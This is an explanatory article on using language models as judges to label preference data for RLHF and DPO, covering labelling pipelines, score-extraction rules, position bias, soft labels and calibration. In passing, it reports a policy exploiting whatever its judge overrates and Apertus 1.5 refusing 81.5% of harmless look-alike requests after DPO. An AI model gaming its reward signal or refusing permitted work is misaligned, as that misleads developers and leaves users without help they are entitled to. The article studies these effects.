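# Language models as preference annotators for RLHF: judge size, score extraction and what RewardBench 2 shows

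## How a language model labels preference data

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on comparisons between answers. By the time RLHF starts, the model has learned to predict text from a large corpus. It has usually also learned to follow instructions by imitating example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Unlike example answers, comparisons record which of two plausible answers people prefer.

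Human annotators originally made these comparisons, but human annotation is slow and expensive. Developers now often prompt a second, general-purpose language model, called the judge, to rate or compare responses instead. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) estimated in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that labelling with a model costs less than a tenth as much as human annotation.

### What preference pairs are for

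A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Suppose the prompt is "Why is the sky blue?" One response explains that air scatters blue light more strongly than red, and the other attributes the colour to reflections from the sea. The annotator marks the first as chosen. The pair doesn't record how much better the first response is, or why, so the model being trained has to learn this from many thousands of pairs.

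The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every response y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻ | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)]))

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of one point gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Adding the same constant to every score does not change these probabilities, so a score has meaning only relative to the scores of other responses.

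A reward model is a language model that outputs a single number, an estimate of r(x, y). Developers train it by adjusting its parameters to make the dataset's labels as probable as possible under the formula. A pair that the model ranks incorrectly has a large effect on training, while a pair where it already scores the chosen response much higher than the rejected one has little effect.

In proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, the model being trained (the policy) writes responses and the reward model scores them. PPO then shifts the policy in small steps towards the kinds of response that scored well. The objective is the reward minus a penalty of λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the SFT model. Without the penalty, the policy can drift towards strange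 text that the reward model overrates.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference dataset, without a separate reward model. It uses the Bradley–Terry formula with β · log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] in place of r(x, y). Here π is the probability the policy gives a response, π_ref is the probability the frozen reference model gives it, and β controls how closely training keeps the policy to the reference model. Training makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one.

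### The labelling pipeline

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) describe a labelling setup in enough detail to follow a prompt through it. Their main collection is about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and they repeated the work on three others of up to 272,000 prompts.

For each prompt, they collected responses from 30 open-weight models in 12 families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. For each combination of prompt and model, they picked one of three principles at random (helpfulness, truthfulness or honesty) and added a matching instruction to the system prompt. Both steps are meant to vary the responses in content and quality, since the policy learns little from a pair of nearly equal answers.

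The judge is Qwen3-235B-A22B, a mixture-of-experts model from Alibaba with 235 billion parameters, about 22 billion of which are active for each token. A system prompt instructs it to act as an impartial judge and reply with only an integer from 1 to 5. Each user message contains a rubric for one of four aspects of quality, the original prompt and one response, so scoring a response takes four requests.

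| Aspect | What the rubric covers | Rating of 1 | Rating of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Correctness first, then depth and usefulness | Serious errors or invented content | Accurate, deep and comprehensive |
| Truthfulness | Conflicts with known facts, with the prompt, or within the response | Unreliable throughout | No invented or contradictory content |
| Honesty | Whether the response's confidence matches its correctness | Confident and entirely wrong | Correct and confident, or exact about where it may be wrong |
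| Instruction following | Whether the response meets the goal and the restrictions | Irrelevant to the task | Meets every requirement |

A human annotator might dispute some of the choices in a rubric like this. On the honesty scale, for example, "I don't know" gets a 3, while a confident answer with major errors gets a 2. The aspects also overlap, because an incorrect answer loses points on at least three of them. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on a Swiss open model, gives correlations of 0.838 to 0.916 between the four aspects, based on 6,235,908 completions scored with almost the same setup and a later version of the same judge. With correlations this high, the average of the four scores is close to a single measure of general quality, and the extra requests add less variety than the rubrics suggest.

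Melikidze and colleagues then turn the judge's output into a number. For each aspect, they average the five possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, instead of using the single digit the judge writes. They then average the four aspect scores, so a response with scores of 4.6, 4.9, 4.1 and 4.4 gets 4.5.

Of two responses to the same prompt, the one with the higher mean score becomes the chosen response and the other becomes the rejected one. Melikidze and colleagues compared nine rules for selecting which two of the 30 responses to pair. They then trained two models on the pairs, a reward model and a DPO policy, both starting from the same 8-billion-parameter SFT model. Generating all the responses to the UltraFeedback prompts took about 600 GPU hours, and scoring them took about 600 more.

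### History: from Constitutional AI to Tülu 3

The practice dates from 2022, when Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained a reward model on a mixture of human and AI preferences in their work on Constitutional AI. They combined this with a procedure in which the language model revises its own answers. Lee and colleagues later pointed out that this work did not compare human and AI feedback directly, so nobody yet knew whether AI feedback could replace human feedback.

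Lee and colleagues at Google made the comparison in a paper first released in 2023, and called the method reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). They gave their judge, PaLM 2 Large, two responses at once and read off its probabilities for the tokens "1" and "2". The order of the responses influenced the result, especially with smaller judges, so they ran every pair again in reverse order and averaged the probabilities. This gave a soft label, such as 0.6 for one response and 0.4 for the other. They trained a reward model on these labels, then used it to train a small policy with a variant of REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than PPO.

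Human evaluators preferred summaries from the policy trained on AI feedback to those from the SFT model 71% of the time. They preferred summaries from a policy trained on human feedback to the SFT model's 73% of the time, and the difference between the two rates was not statistically significant. In dialogues testing harmlessness, the evaluators rated 88% of the AI-feedback policy's responses as harmless, compared with 76% of the human-feedback policy's. However, the tasks were narrow, covering only summaries of Reddit posts and two kinds of dialogue.

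UltraFeedback, which Ganqu Cui and colleagues released in 2023, extended AI labelling to general instructions and a pool of different models. Its pipeline samples four responses to each prompt, and a judge rates each one. The highest-rated response becomes the chosen response, and one of the other three is picked at random as the rejected response. The aspect rubrics in the table above derive from this project.

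Lambert, Morrison and colleagues published a complete open recipe, with data and code, in *Tülu 3* (2024). The recipe starts with SFT, followed by DPO and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which gives a reward only when a check confirms that the response is correct, for instance in mathematics. For the DPO stage, they compared completions from their own SFT model with outputs from other models, so that the pairs included text the policy itself writes.

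GPT-4o judged the responses in the Tülu 3 preference data. A diagram in the RLHF Book's *from research to practice* slides shows that it also wrote some of those responses. In *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026), DPO on this data moved the policy's brand recommendations 8 percentage points towards those of GPT-4o (90% interval 2 to 14), although a search of the data found hardly any explicit brand recommendations. Because GPT-4o had both roles, it is hard to tell whether its verdicts or its own responses caused the shift. The comparison also used a later release of GPT-4o than the one that labelled the data.

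### Labelling in open projects of 2025 and 2026

Recent open projects follow the same basic pipeline but vary its parts, including the judge. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, uses GPT-4.1 for part of its preference data, and *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) uses Gemini 3.5 Flash. Both judges are commercial models accessed through an API. Other teams chose open-weight judges, which they can run themselves. For example, the Japanese project behind the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a mixture-of-experts model with about 117 billion parameters, 5 billion of them active.

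The LLM-jp team also dropped the pool of outside models and instead sampled four responses to each prompt from the SFT model they were about to train. The judge rated most responses for helpfulness from 1 to 10, and responses to safety prompts from 1 to 5. The highest-rated response became the chosen one and the lowest-rated became the rejected one. For helpfulness, the team kept a pair only if the best response scored above 6 and led the worst by at least 2 points. This left 154,561 pairs, including the safety data, for the 8-billion-parameter model. DPO on these pairs was the last stage of training.

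The CantoneseLLM team likewise drew four candidates per prompt from their SFT checkpoints. They ranked the candidates by a composite of the judge's scores, the language of the reasoning, and the lengths of the reasoning and answer. A candidate whose reasoning was not in Cantonese could not become the chosen response. The team had also tried labeling candidates by the system prompt that produced them, with one prompt meant to produce better responses and the other worse ones. The judge's scores contradicted those labels, so the team selected pairs by score instead.

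Judges tend to favour longer responses, and a policy trained on their labels becomes wordy, so the labels need a correction for length. The Olmo team limited the length difference between chosen and rejected responses to 100 tokens in their chat and multi-turn data. LLM-jp-4 limits the length ratio between the two final answers to 1.5. CantoneseLLM v2 instead requires the chosen response to have the longer final answer. These rules would produce quite different datasets from the same scores.

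Some preference pairs don't need a judge. In delta learning, developers take the chosen response from a large model and the rejected response from a small one, on the assumption that the large model usually answers better. *Olmo 3* uses Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B for this. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the DPO data for the Olmo 3 model without explicit reasoning consists of 125,000 such pairs, 125,000 pairs judged by GPT-4.1 and 10,000 multi-turn pairs. The team used only delta learning for the reasoning version of Olmo 3, because a judge needs a varied pool of responses to choose from and few open models at the time produced reasoning traces.

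*Apertus* (2025), which describes the first Apertus model, used a different kind of rubric. It put the full text of the Swiss AI Charter, a list of eleven principles for chatbots, into the prompt of Qwen3-32B and had it score how well each completion adhered to them. To test the scores, it had the same model make a good completion worse step by step and checked whether the scores fell in the same order. This is a fairly weak test because the same model introduced the flaws and graded them.

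### Labelling, rewarding and evaluating

In all these cases the judge labels a dataset once, before training. The labels then stay fixed while the policy changes, and other developers can inspect and reuse them.

A judge can also supply rewards during training. Lee and colleagues tried this, calling it direct RLAIF. The judge rates each new response from 1 to 10, and the rating, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, replaces the reward model's score. They did this because a reward model learns from responses that the initial policy wrote, and becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from them. The Olmo team use Qwen3 32B in this way for open-ended chat, where no program can check the answer, and the judge returns a score between 0 and 1. This method requires a call to the judge for every response in training. The policy can also find and exploit whatever the judge overrates, which it cannot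 do with a finished dataset.

The third use is to evaluate finished models. The LLM-jp team had GPT-5.4 grade conversations with their models and reported the average of three runs. They had used a different judge to make their labels, which is a sensible precaution because a policy trained on one judge's labels may score well with that judge without otherwise improving.

Some experiments deliberately use the same judge for labelling and evaluation. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses one "gold-standard" judge to provide the labels for training smaller judges, and then to evaluate the policies that those smaller judges helped to train. Any shortfall therefore comes from the training in between, not from a difference between two graders' preferences. The design doesn't test whether people would agree with the gold-standard judge.

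### Two meanings of annotation quality

Researchers use "annotation quality" for two measurements. The first is agreement with reference labels. Lee and colleagues converted each soft label into a single choice, so that 0.6 against 0.4 counts as a vote for the first response, and computed the share of votes that matched the human annotator's. Benchmarks such as RewardBench 2 apply the same idea to fixed sets of responses whose correct ranking is known. This kind of test requires no training, but it is only as reliable as the reference labels. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) treats human labels as a noisy target because they carry the annotators' biases.

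For the other measurement, researchers train a policy or a reward model on the labels and test it with human evaluators or benchmarks. This is closer to what developers want to know, but the result depends on the starting model, the training method and the choice of tests. It also varies with the random seed. Melikidze and colleagues trained repeatedly with different seeds and disregarded differences below 0.008 in their average benchmark score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

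The same preference data can look good on one test and bad on another, as happened with Apertus 1.5. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) collects the developers' figures for the 8-billion-parameter model. The model's win rate for adherence to the Charter rose from 34 to 57 with DPO. Its refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones rose from 3.6% to 81.5% over the alignment stages as a whole, and most of that increase also came during DPO.

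Labels can also work well for training when nobody has checked them individually. In a comparison in *Olmo 3*, the SFT model started from a benchmark average of 51.9. DPO on the best set of GPT-judged pairs raised it to 57.4, and DPO on delta-learning pairs, which always label the larger model's answer as better, raised it to 57.6. Combining the two kinds of pairs raised it to 60.4. Some of the size-based labels must be wrong, since a small model occasionally gives the better answer, but they improved the policy as much as the judge's labels did. When Melikidze and colleagues compared their nine selection rules on the UltraFeedback prompts, pairs of the same kind, from the large and the small Qwen3 model, produced the best policy under DPO but the weakest reward model.

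## Ways to read a score from a judge

Two teams can give the same judge the same rubric and responses and get different labels because they extract the score differently. A language model writes text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. Before each token, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The model then picks a token, usually at random according to these probabilities. A team can extract the score from either the token the judge picked or the probabilities it picked from.

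### The extraction rules

The simplest method is to use the integer that the judge writes. The judge replies "4", or ends a longer reply with "Rating: 4", and a program searches the text for the number. This works with any judge, but because the judge's output is sampled randomly, the same response can get different ratings on different runs. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su et al., 2025) tested 12 judges, each of which rated every response ten times at a temperature of 0.7. (Temperature controls the randomness of sampling, and at 0 the model always picks the most probable token.) With the most consistent judges, 70–80% of the ratings matched the most common rating for that response. With two small judges, Prometheus-v2 7B and Llama 8B, 40–50% did.

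The program also needs a default score for replies in which it finds no rating. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) uses the lowest score, 1. This penalises the response being judged for the judge's formatting error.

Another rule takes the most probable rating token (the mode) at the position where the rating belongs. At temperature 0, a judge that follows the format writes this same rating, so this rule usually agrees with parsing the written rating, and both give a discrete score. Reading the probabilities avoids parsing errors.

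The expected score uses the whole distribution over ratings. For a scale from 1 to 5, let ℓ₁ to ℓ₅ be the judge's logits for the five digits. Melikidze and colleagues compute:

p(k) = exp(ℓₖ) / [exp(ℓ₁) + exp(ℓ₂) + exp(ℓ₃) + exp(ℓ₄) + exp(ℓ₅)]

aspect score = 1·p(1) + 2·p(2) + 3·p(3) + 4·p(4) + 5·p(5)

overall score = the sum of the aspect scores / the number of aspects

The first line applies a softmax to only the five rating tokens, so their probabilities add up to 1 no matter how much probability the judge gave to other tokens. Lee and colleagues used the same kind of weighted sum in direct RLAIF.

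Developers who can see only the judge's text can estimate the expected score by asking for the rating several times and averaging the answers. *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025) did this with 20 runs at temperature 1, on a scale from 0 to 4. The average approaches the expected score as the number of runs grows, but every run adds to the cost.

For a pairwise comparison, a softmax over the two label tokens, such as "1" and "2", gives the probability that the judge prefers the response in each position. Averaged over both orders, as in RLAIF, the preference probability for response A is:

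q = ½ · [P("1" when A comes first) + P("2" when A comes second)]

A judge can also answer a yes-or-no question about a single response, such as whether it is correct. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) computes the score by dividing the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Each answer's probability is the sum over all the tokens that express it, since a vocabulary may contain several versions of a word, with different capitalization or a leading space.

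### What access each rule needs

| Rule | Possible values | Access needed | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written integer | The ratings on the scale | Text only | 1 |
| Most probable rating token | The ratings on the scale | Top log-probabilities | 1 |
| Expected score | Anything between the lowest and highest rating | Top log-probabilities if they cover the likely ratings, otherwise full logits | 1 |
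| Average of n sampled ratings | Steps of 1/n | Text only | n |
| Pairwise preference probability | 0 to 1 | Top log-probabilities covering both labels | 2 |

The request counts are for one aspect of one response, or for one pair.

A log-probability is the logarithm of a token's probability. It differs from the token's logit by a constant shared by all tokens, which cancels in the restricted softmax. Log-probabilities therefore give the same expected score as logits, as long as they are available for every rating. Commercial APIs return them only for the most probable tokens, and OpenAI's returned at most 20 when Wang and colleagues used it. Developers who run an open-weight judge themselves can read all the logits, but they often use serving software that also returns only the top tokens. Melikidze and colleagues set theirs to return the top 20.

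Developers with access to the model's weights can also read its internal activations. Girrbach and colleagues trained linear probes (simple classifiers) on the activations at the position where the rating would appear. These probes can recover information that is missing from the output probabilities. However, a probe needs labelled training data, so it is more like a reward model than a prompted judge.

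### Two worked examples

Suppose a judge rates responses A and B with these probabilities:

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Most probable | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 5 | 4.65 |
| Response B | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 5 | 4.20 |

For A, the expected score is 3 × 0.05 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0.70 = 4.65. For B, it is 2 × 0.05 + 3 × 0.15 + 4 × 0.35 + 5 × 0.45 = 4.20. The most probable rating is 5 for both, so the discrete scores tie, but A's expected score is 0.45 higher.

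If the judge instead samples one rating for each response, A gets the higher rating 44% of the time, B gets it 15% of the time, and they tie the remaining 41%. When each response's score is the average of 20 sampled ratings, B ties or beats A in about 3% of cases. The expected score gives the same order every time and needs only one request per response.

Ties like this are common because judges give most responses high ratings, a pattern called score saturation. Girrbach and colleagues compared their judges' ratings with GPT-4's preferences. On a scale from 1 to 5, Llama 3 70B rated the response GPT-4 preferred strictly higher in 50.1% of pairs and higher or equal in 92.6%, so the two responses tied in 42.5% of pairs. A scale from 1 to 10 reduced ties to 27.1%.

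Ranking responses by expected score can also reverse their order from a ranking by most probable rating. Suppose the judge puts 30% on a rating of 1 and 70% on a rating of 5 for response C, and 100% on a rating of 4 for response D. C has the higher most probable rating, 5 against 4, but its expected score is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 5 = 3.8, which is lower than D's 4.

Either choice can be reasonable. C might contain a claim that is either exactly right or badly wrong, so a developer who wants to avoid serious errors would choose D. But if the judge rated the two responses many times, C would win 70% of the comparisons. Wang and colleagues tested rules that support each choice. One compares how often each response would win over repeated ratings, which favours C. Another subtracts a measure of downside risk from the expected score, which favours D because it lowers C to about 2.3 and leaves D at 4.

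### Position bias and order swapping

In pairwise comparison, judges often favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. Lee and colleagues measured this on pairs of summaries with three sizes of PaLM 2. They swapped the two responses and counted how often the judge chose the same position again, which contradicted its first choice.

| Judge | Chose the same position both times | Position it favoured in those cases |
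|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 Large | 18% | First, in 94% |
| PaLM 2 Small | 21% | Second, in 91% |
| PaLM 2 Extra-Small | 56% | Second, in 99% |

The smallest judge gave contradictory judgments on more than half the pairs. The direction of the position bias also changed with judge size, so a developer can't apply the same correction to every judge.

Averaging the judge's results over the two orders reduces the bias, but it matters whether you average before or after turning them into verdicts. Suppose the judge gives A a 95% chance of being better when A comes first and a 40% chance when A comes second. Turning each probability into a verdict first gives one vote for A and one for B, a tie. Averaging the probabilities first gives 67.5% for A, because the average reflects that the preference for A in one order was much stronger than the preference for B in the other.

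Wang and colleagues compared the two procedures on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, with Llama-3.1-8B as the judge. Each RewardBench item pairs two responses, one of which is known to be better, and the judge could choose either response or declare a tie. Accuracy was 56.7% when they took the most probable verdict in each order and then combined the verdicts, counting ties as half correct. It rose to 73.1% when they averaged the probabilities across the two orders before taking the most probable verdict. This suggests that a small judge's probabilities contain useful information even when its two verdicts contradict each other.

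Averaging a judge's scores over both response orders doesn't help if the scores depend only on position. If a judge gives 99% to whichever response comes first, the average is 50% for every pair, so the labels don't show which response is better. Rating each response in a separate prompt avoids this problem, but then the judge can't compare the responses directly.

### From scores to hard labels

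Ordinary preference pairs contain a hard label, which records only which response is better. A and B above would get the same label if their scores were 4.9 and 1.6. They would also get it whether a pairwise judge preferred A with a probability of 51% or 99%. When that probability is near 50%, a tiny change in the judge's output can reverse the label.

Hard labels discard the gap between two scores, which can vary widely. When Melikidze and colleagues paired the best and worst of the 30 responses to each prompt, the chosen responses had a mean score of 4.93 and the rejected ones 1.61. When they used double Thompson sampling, which looks for two strong candidates, the means were 4.86 and 4.58. With hard labels, a reward model or DPO policy is trained on both datasets simply to prefer the chosen response to the rejected one. Requiring a minimum gap, such as the LLM-jp team's 2 points, removes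 the closest pairs but still treats all the others alike.

### Soft labels in the training loss

A soft label keeps the probability q that the first response is better. To train a reward model on it, let d be the reward model's score for the first response minus its score for the second. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the model's own probability that the first is better is σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)). The cross-entropy loss compares this with the label:

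loss = −q · log σ(d) − (1 − q) · log[1 − σ(d)]

With q = 1, the second term disappears and the loss is the usual one for hard labels. It keeps falling as d grows, so training on that pair always pushes the scores further apart. With q = 0.6, the loss is lowest where σ(d) = 0.6, at a gap of about 0.41, and with q = 0.9 it is lowest at a gap of about 2.2. A reward model trained on soft labels can therefore learn that some responses are only slightly better than others.

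This approach dates from the start of AI preference labelling. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), the judge saw two responses as options (A) and (B), along with a principle for choosing the less harmful one, picked at random from a set of 16 for each comparison. The team computed the log-probability of each option, normalised the probabilities to sum to 1, and used these soft labels as training targets. They found soft labels much better than hard ones, and suggested that this was because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated. Lee and colleagues later used their soft labels in the same way.

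Soft labels became less useful when the judge in *Constitutional AI* reasoned before it answered. The reasoning usually stated which option was better, so the probability that followed was close to 0 or 1. Clamping the probabilities to between 20% and 80% helped slightly, and clamping them to between 40% and 60% helped more. With the 40%–60% range, a label of 99% becomes 60%, and the score gap that best fits the label falls from about 4.6 to 0.41. Clamping prevents extreme training targets, but it can't restore the differences in confidence that the reasoning removed.

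Soft labels work with DPO too. Here d is the difference between the log-ratio terms that DPO uses in place of reward scores, and one option is to put it into the same loss. Training then aims for a fixed gap between the responses, such as 0.41 for a label of 0.6. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) calls this the conservative method and proposes an alternative that averages the likelihoods of the two responses geometrically, with q and 1 − q as weights. This amounts to multiplying d by 2q − 1 inside the ordinary loss:

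loss = −log σ[(2q − 1) · d]

A pair with q = 0.5 then has no effect, and a pair with q = 0.6 has its gap multiplied by 0.2. At the start of training, when the policy equals the reference model and d is 0, both methods push the policy a fifth as hard for q = 0.6 as for a hard label. After that, the conservative method stops widening the gap when it reaches the target, while the geometric method keeps widening it gently. In the paper's experiments, the conservative method matched the preference probabilities better, but the geometric method produced better responses. The paper attributes this to a difference between the objectives of modelling preferences accurately and writing good text.

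Separate ratings can also provide a soft label. For A and B in the first worked example, A has a 64% chance of receiving the higher rating, counting ties as half a win. Putting the 0.45 difference in expected scores into the Bradley–Terry formula gives 61% instead, but this arbitrarily treats one point on the rating scale as one unit of reward. Melikidze and colleagues do not need this assumption because they use the expected scores only to decide which response is chosen and which is rejected.

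### Assumptions behind the expected score

#### Equal spacing

A weighted average treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, which rubrics rarely justify. If a developer thinks a response rated 4 is closer to a 3 than to a 5 and counts it as 3.5, then D's score in the second example drops to 3.5, below C's 3.8. The most probable rating doesn't have this problem, because it depends only on the order of the ratings.

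#### Calibrated probabilities

The expected score also treats token probabilities as a measure of the judge's confidence. Suppose a judge is overconfident, as if its temperature had been halved. The probabilities for C change from 30% and 70% to about 16% and 84%, and its expected score rises from 3.8 to 4.38. C now beats D, although the judge's most probable rating for each response hasn't changed.

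For pairwise labels, researchers can check calibration by comparing the judge's probabilities with how often each response is better. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) did this on 490 pairs. Most of the token probabilities were above 0.8 or below 0.2. In the group with the lowest probabilities, the judge gave response A a 3% chance of being better on average, but A was better in 31% of cases. The mean error across groups was 0.27. It fell to 0.12 when the judge wrote its probability as text, which also works without access to log-probabilities. Where the written probabilities averaged 69%, though, response A was better only 46% of the time.

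The better calibration in *Constitutional AI* came from a pre-trained model, on questions about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The two results involve different models and questions, so a developer has to check calibration for each judge and task.

Ratings are harder to check because no outcome would show that a 70% probability of a 5 was right. One possible test is whether the judge's ratings spread out more where people disagree. Wang and colleagues tried this on 961 comparisons with several human verdicts each. The correlations were weak, between 0.14 and 0.24 for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B when the models rated each response separately.

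#### One line of reasoning

If the judge reasons before rating, the probabilities at the rating position depend on the reasoning it wrote. *G-VEval* (2024), which describes a method for scoring image captions, gives the full expected score as an average over all possible lines of reasoning, each weighted by its probability. A single line of reasoning approximates this average well only if the others would lead to nearly the same score. Lee and colleagues tried sampling several and averaging the results for pairwise labels, but agreement with human annotators fell. They suspected that the randomly sampled reasoning was of lower quality.

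#### Probability outside the rating tokens

The restricted softmax ignores every token that isn't a rating. If the judge is about to begin a sentence with "The response", the five digits might have a combined probability of only 2%. The formula scales this up to 100% and returns a score that looks normal. Prometheus-v2, a model fine-tuned for judging, failed in the tests by Girrbach and colleagues because it did not follow the instruction to output only a rating.

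The formula printed by Girrbach and colleagues doesn't rescale, so any probability on other tokens lowers the score. If 20% of the probability were on other tokens, A's 4.65 would become 3.72. It is safer to rescale and also record the total probability of the rating tokens. When a reply had no fixed format, Wang and colleagues accepted a position as the rating only if the rating tokens' total probability there was above 50%. With open-weight judges that did not reason first, they started the reply with text such as "Rating A:", so that the next token should be a number.

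#### Truncated log-probabilities

A rating that is missing from the API's list counts as having zero probability. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025), which used lists of only five tokens, handled missing scores this way. On a short scale the numerical error is usually tiny, since a missing rating can't be more probable than the last token on the list. But counting missing ratings as zero can bring back ties. When Melikidze and colleagues let their judge reason first, in 88.4% of pairs the top 20 tokens included only one rating for every aspect of both responses. After rescaling, that rating had a probability of exactly 1, and the expected score became an integer again.

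Truncation removes more of the probability on a longer scale. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate responses from 1 to 99 without reasoning, the ratings among the top 20 tokens held only 88–90% of the probability on average. The longer scale was also less fine-grained than it looks, because probability clustered at multiples of 5. In a test with reasoning, each multiple of 5 had an average probability of 0.036, compared with 0.002 for each adjacent number.

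#### Ratings that span several tokens

Some models split "10" into the tokens "1" and "0". On a scale from 1 to 10, the probability of the token "1" then covers ratings of both 1 and 10. If a judge gives 60% to a 10 and 40% to a 9, the correct expected score is 9.6. A program that reads only the next token would compute 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 9 = 4.2. To separate the two ratings, the program has to add "1" to the reply and read the probability that "0" comes next. A scale that ends at 5 or 9 avoids the extra step.

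Even a one-digit rating may come after other tokens. In an example from *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, the model's reply was "Score", a colon, a space, "3", and an asterisk with line breaks. The program has to find the digit in the reply and read the alternative tokens at that position.

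## Experiments that change only the scoring method

Researchers compare extraction rules by keeping the judge and the responses fixed and changing only how they read the score. In most such tests, the expected score orders pairs of responses more accurately than a discrete score does, mainly because it breaks ties. Letting the judge reason before it rates can raise or lower accuracy, depending on the judge, the task, the rating format and the extraction rule.

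### One judge in four configurations

Melikidze and colleagues tested four ways of using their judge, Qwen3-235B-A22B, on 60,829 UltraFeedback prompts, each with two responses from their pool of models. The judge either reasoned before rating or gave only a rating, and the team took either the written integer or the expected score. Rating four aspects of each response took about 486,000 requests per configuration. The team counted a win when the preferred response got a higher overall score, and a tie when the two scores were identical.

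| Configuration | Win rate | Tie rate | Parse errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score, no reasoning | 76.70% | 0.0% | 0 |
| Written integer, no reasoning | 75.36% | 14.7% | 275 |
| Expected score after reasoning | 73.54% | 11.3% | 120 |
| Written integer after reasoning | 73.37% | 12.1% | 20,181 |

When the judge reasoned before rating, the two extraction rules gave almost the same result. In 88.4% of pairs, the judge's probabilities were concentrated on single ratings, so the expected score was an average of integers. Most of these pairs still had a winner, because the average of four ratings from 1 to 5 can take 17 different values.

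With reasoning, the judge's written ratings tied slightly less often (12.1%, against 14.7% without it). They therefore became a little more varied, even though the probabilities behind them lost nearly all their variation.

The 20,181 parse errors are about 4% of the requests in that configuration. Each pair depends on eight ratings, so if the errors were independent, about 29% of pairs would have at least one error. The win rate then depends partly on the score that the program assigns to replies it cannot parse.

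The largest difference was in speed, with the judge processing about 12,000 samples an hour without reasoning and about 800 with it. At the slower rate, the team's scoring would have taken about 9,000 GPU hours instead of 600.

### Two readings of the win rate

With so many pairs, sampling error on each win rate is below 0.2 percentage points. The larger uncertainty is whether ties count in the denominator. The paper defines the win rate as the percentage of samples with a strictly higher score for the preferred response, which suggests that they do. In that case, the written integer without reasoning won 75.4% of pairs, tied 14.7% and lost 9.9%, while the expected score lost 23.3%. Giving half credit for ties would then put the written integer ahead. If the win rates instead exclude ties, the expected score stays ahead.

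| Configuration | Half credit for ties, if the win rate covers all pairs | Half credit for ties, if it covers only untied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score, no reasoning | 76.7% | 76.7% |
| Written integer, no reasoning | 82.7% | 71.6% |
| Expected score after reasoning | 79.2% | 70.9% |
| Written integer after reasoning | 79.4% | 70.5% |

The second reading seems likelier, although it doesn't match the paper's wording. If the expected score only broke ties and kept the order of every pair that the written integers had separated, the first reading implies that its wins rose by 1.3 points and its losses by 13.4. It would then have chosen the preferred response in only 9% of the ties, while a judge whose probabilities carried no information would choose it in 50%. On the same assumption, the second reading implies about 84%, which is high, since ties should be the harder pairs, but far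 more plausible than 9%.

The paper also doesn't define the "preferred response". UltraFeedback's published labels can't supply it directly, because they are for other responses to the same prompts. It can't come from the expected scores in the first row either, or that configuration would have won every pair. The preferred response could be the one another judge chose, or the one from the larger model in each pair, as in delta learning. If it were the larger model's response, some of the losses would be cases where the smaller model gave the better answer and the judge correctly scored it higher.

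An earlier version of the paper and the version accepted at ICML 2026 describe the win rate in the same words. The guide that Melikidze and colleagues published with their code covers how to run the annotation scripts, but not how to compute this rate. The comparison is therefore good evidence about ties, parse errors and speed, but weak evidence about accuracy. Only the written integer gets worse with reasoning under both readings of the win rate. Reasoning helps the expected score under one reading and hurts it under the other.

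### The same probabilities, read in two ways

The ICML version adds a more controlled comparison. Melikidze and colleagues had the judge rate without reasoning, then compared the most probable rating with the expected score from the same probabilities, so only the arithmetic differed.

On RewardBench 2, the expected score reached a mean of 0.744, compared with 0.698 for the most probable rating. On the Ties subset, which includes questions with several equally good answers, the figures were 0.833 and 0.729. The paper labels the Ties figures "Tie Rate", but it reports 0.833 elsewhere as the judge's Ties score, so they are scores on the subset rather than shares of tied ratings.

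Ties is one of six subsets weighted equally in the mean, so its gain of 0.104 contributes about 0.017 of the overall gain of 0.046. The other five subsets must have improved by about 0.034 on average, so the expected score also helped outside Ties, the subset designed to test similar answers.

Results on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions, were mixed. The expected score agreed with human choices 62.7% of the time, compared with 60.4% for the most probable rating, but its rank correlation (Spearman) with human annotations was slightly lower, at 0.67 against 0.70. The paper gives no error ranges for these figures, so neither rule has a clear advantage on this benchmark. For preference pairs, agreement on individual choices is more relevant than rank correlation.

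### How much of the gain comes from breaking ties

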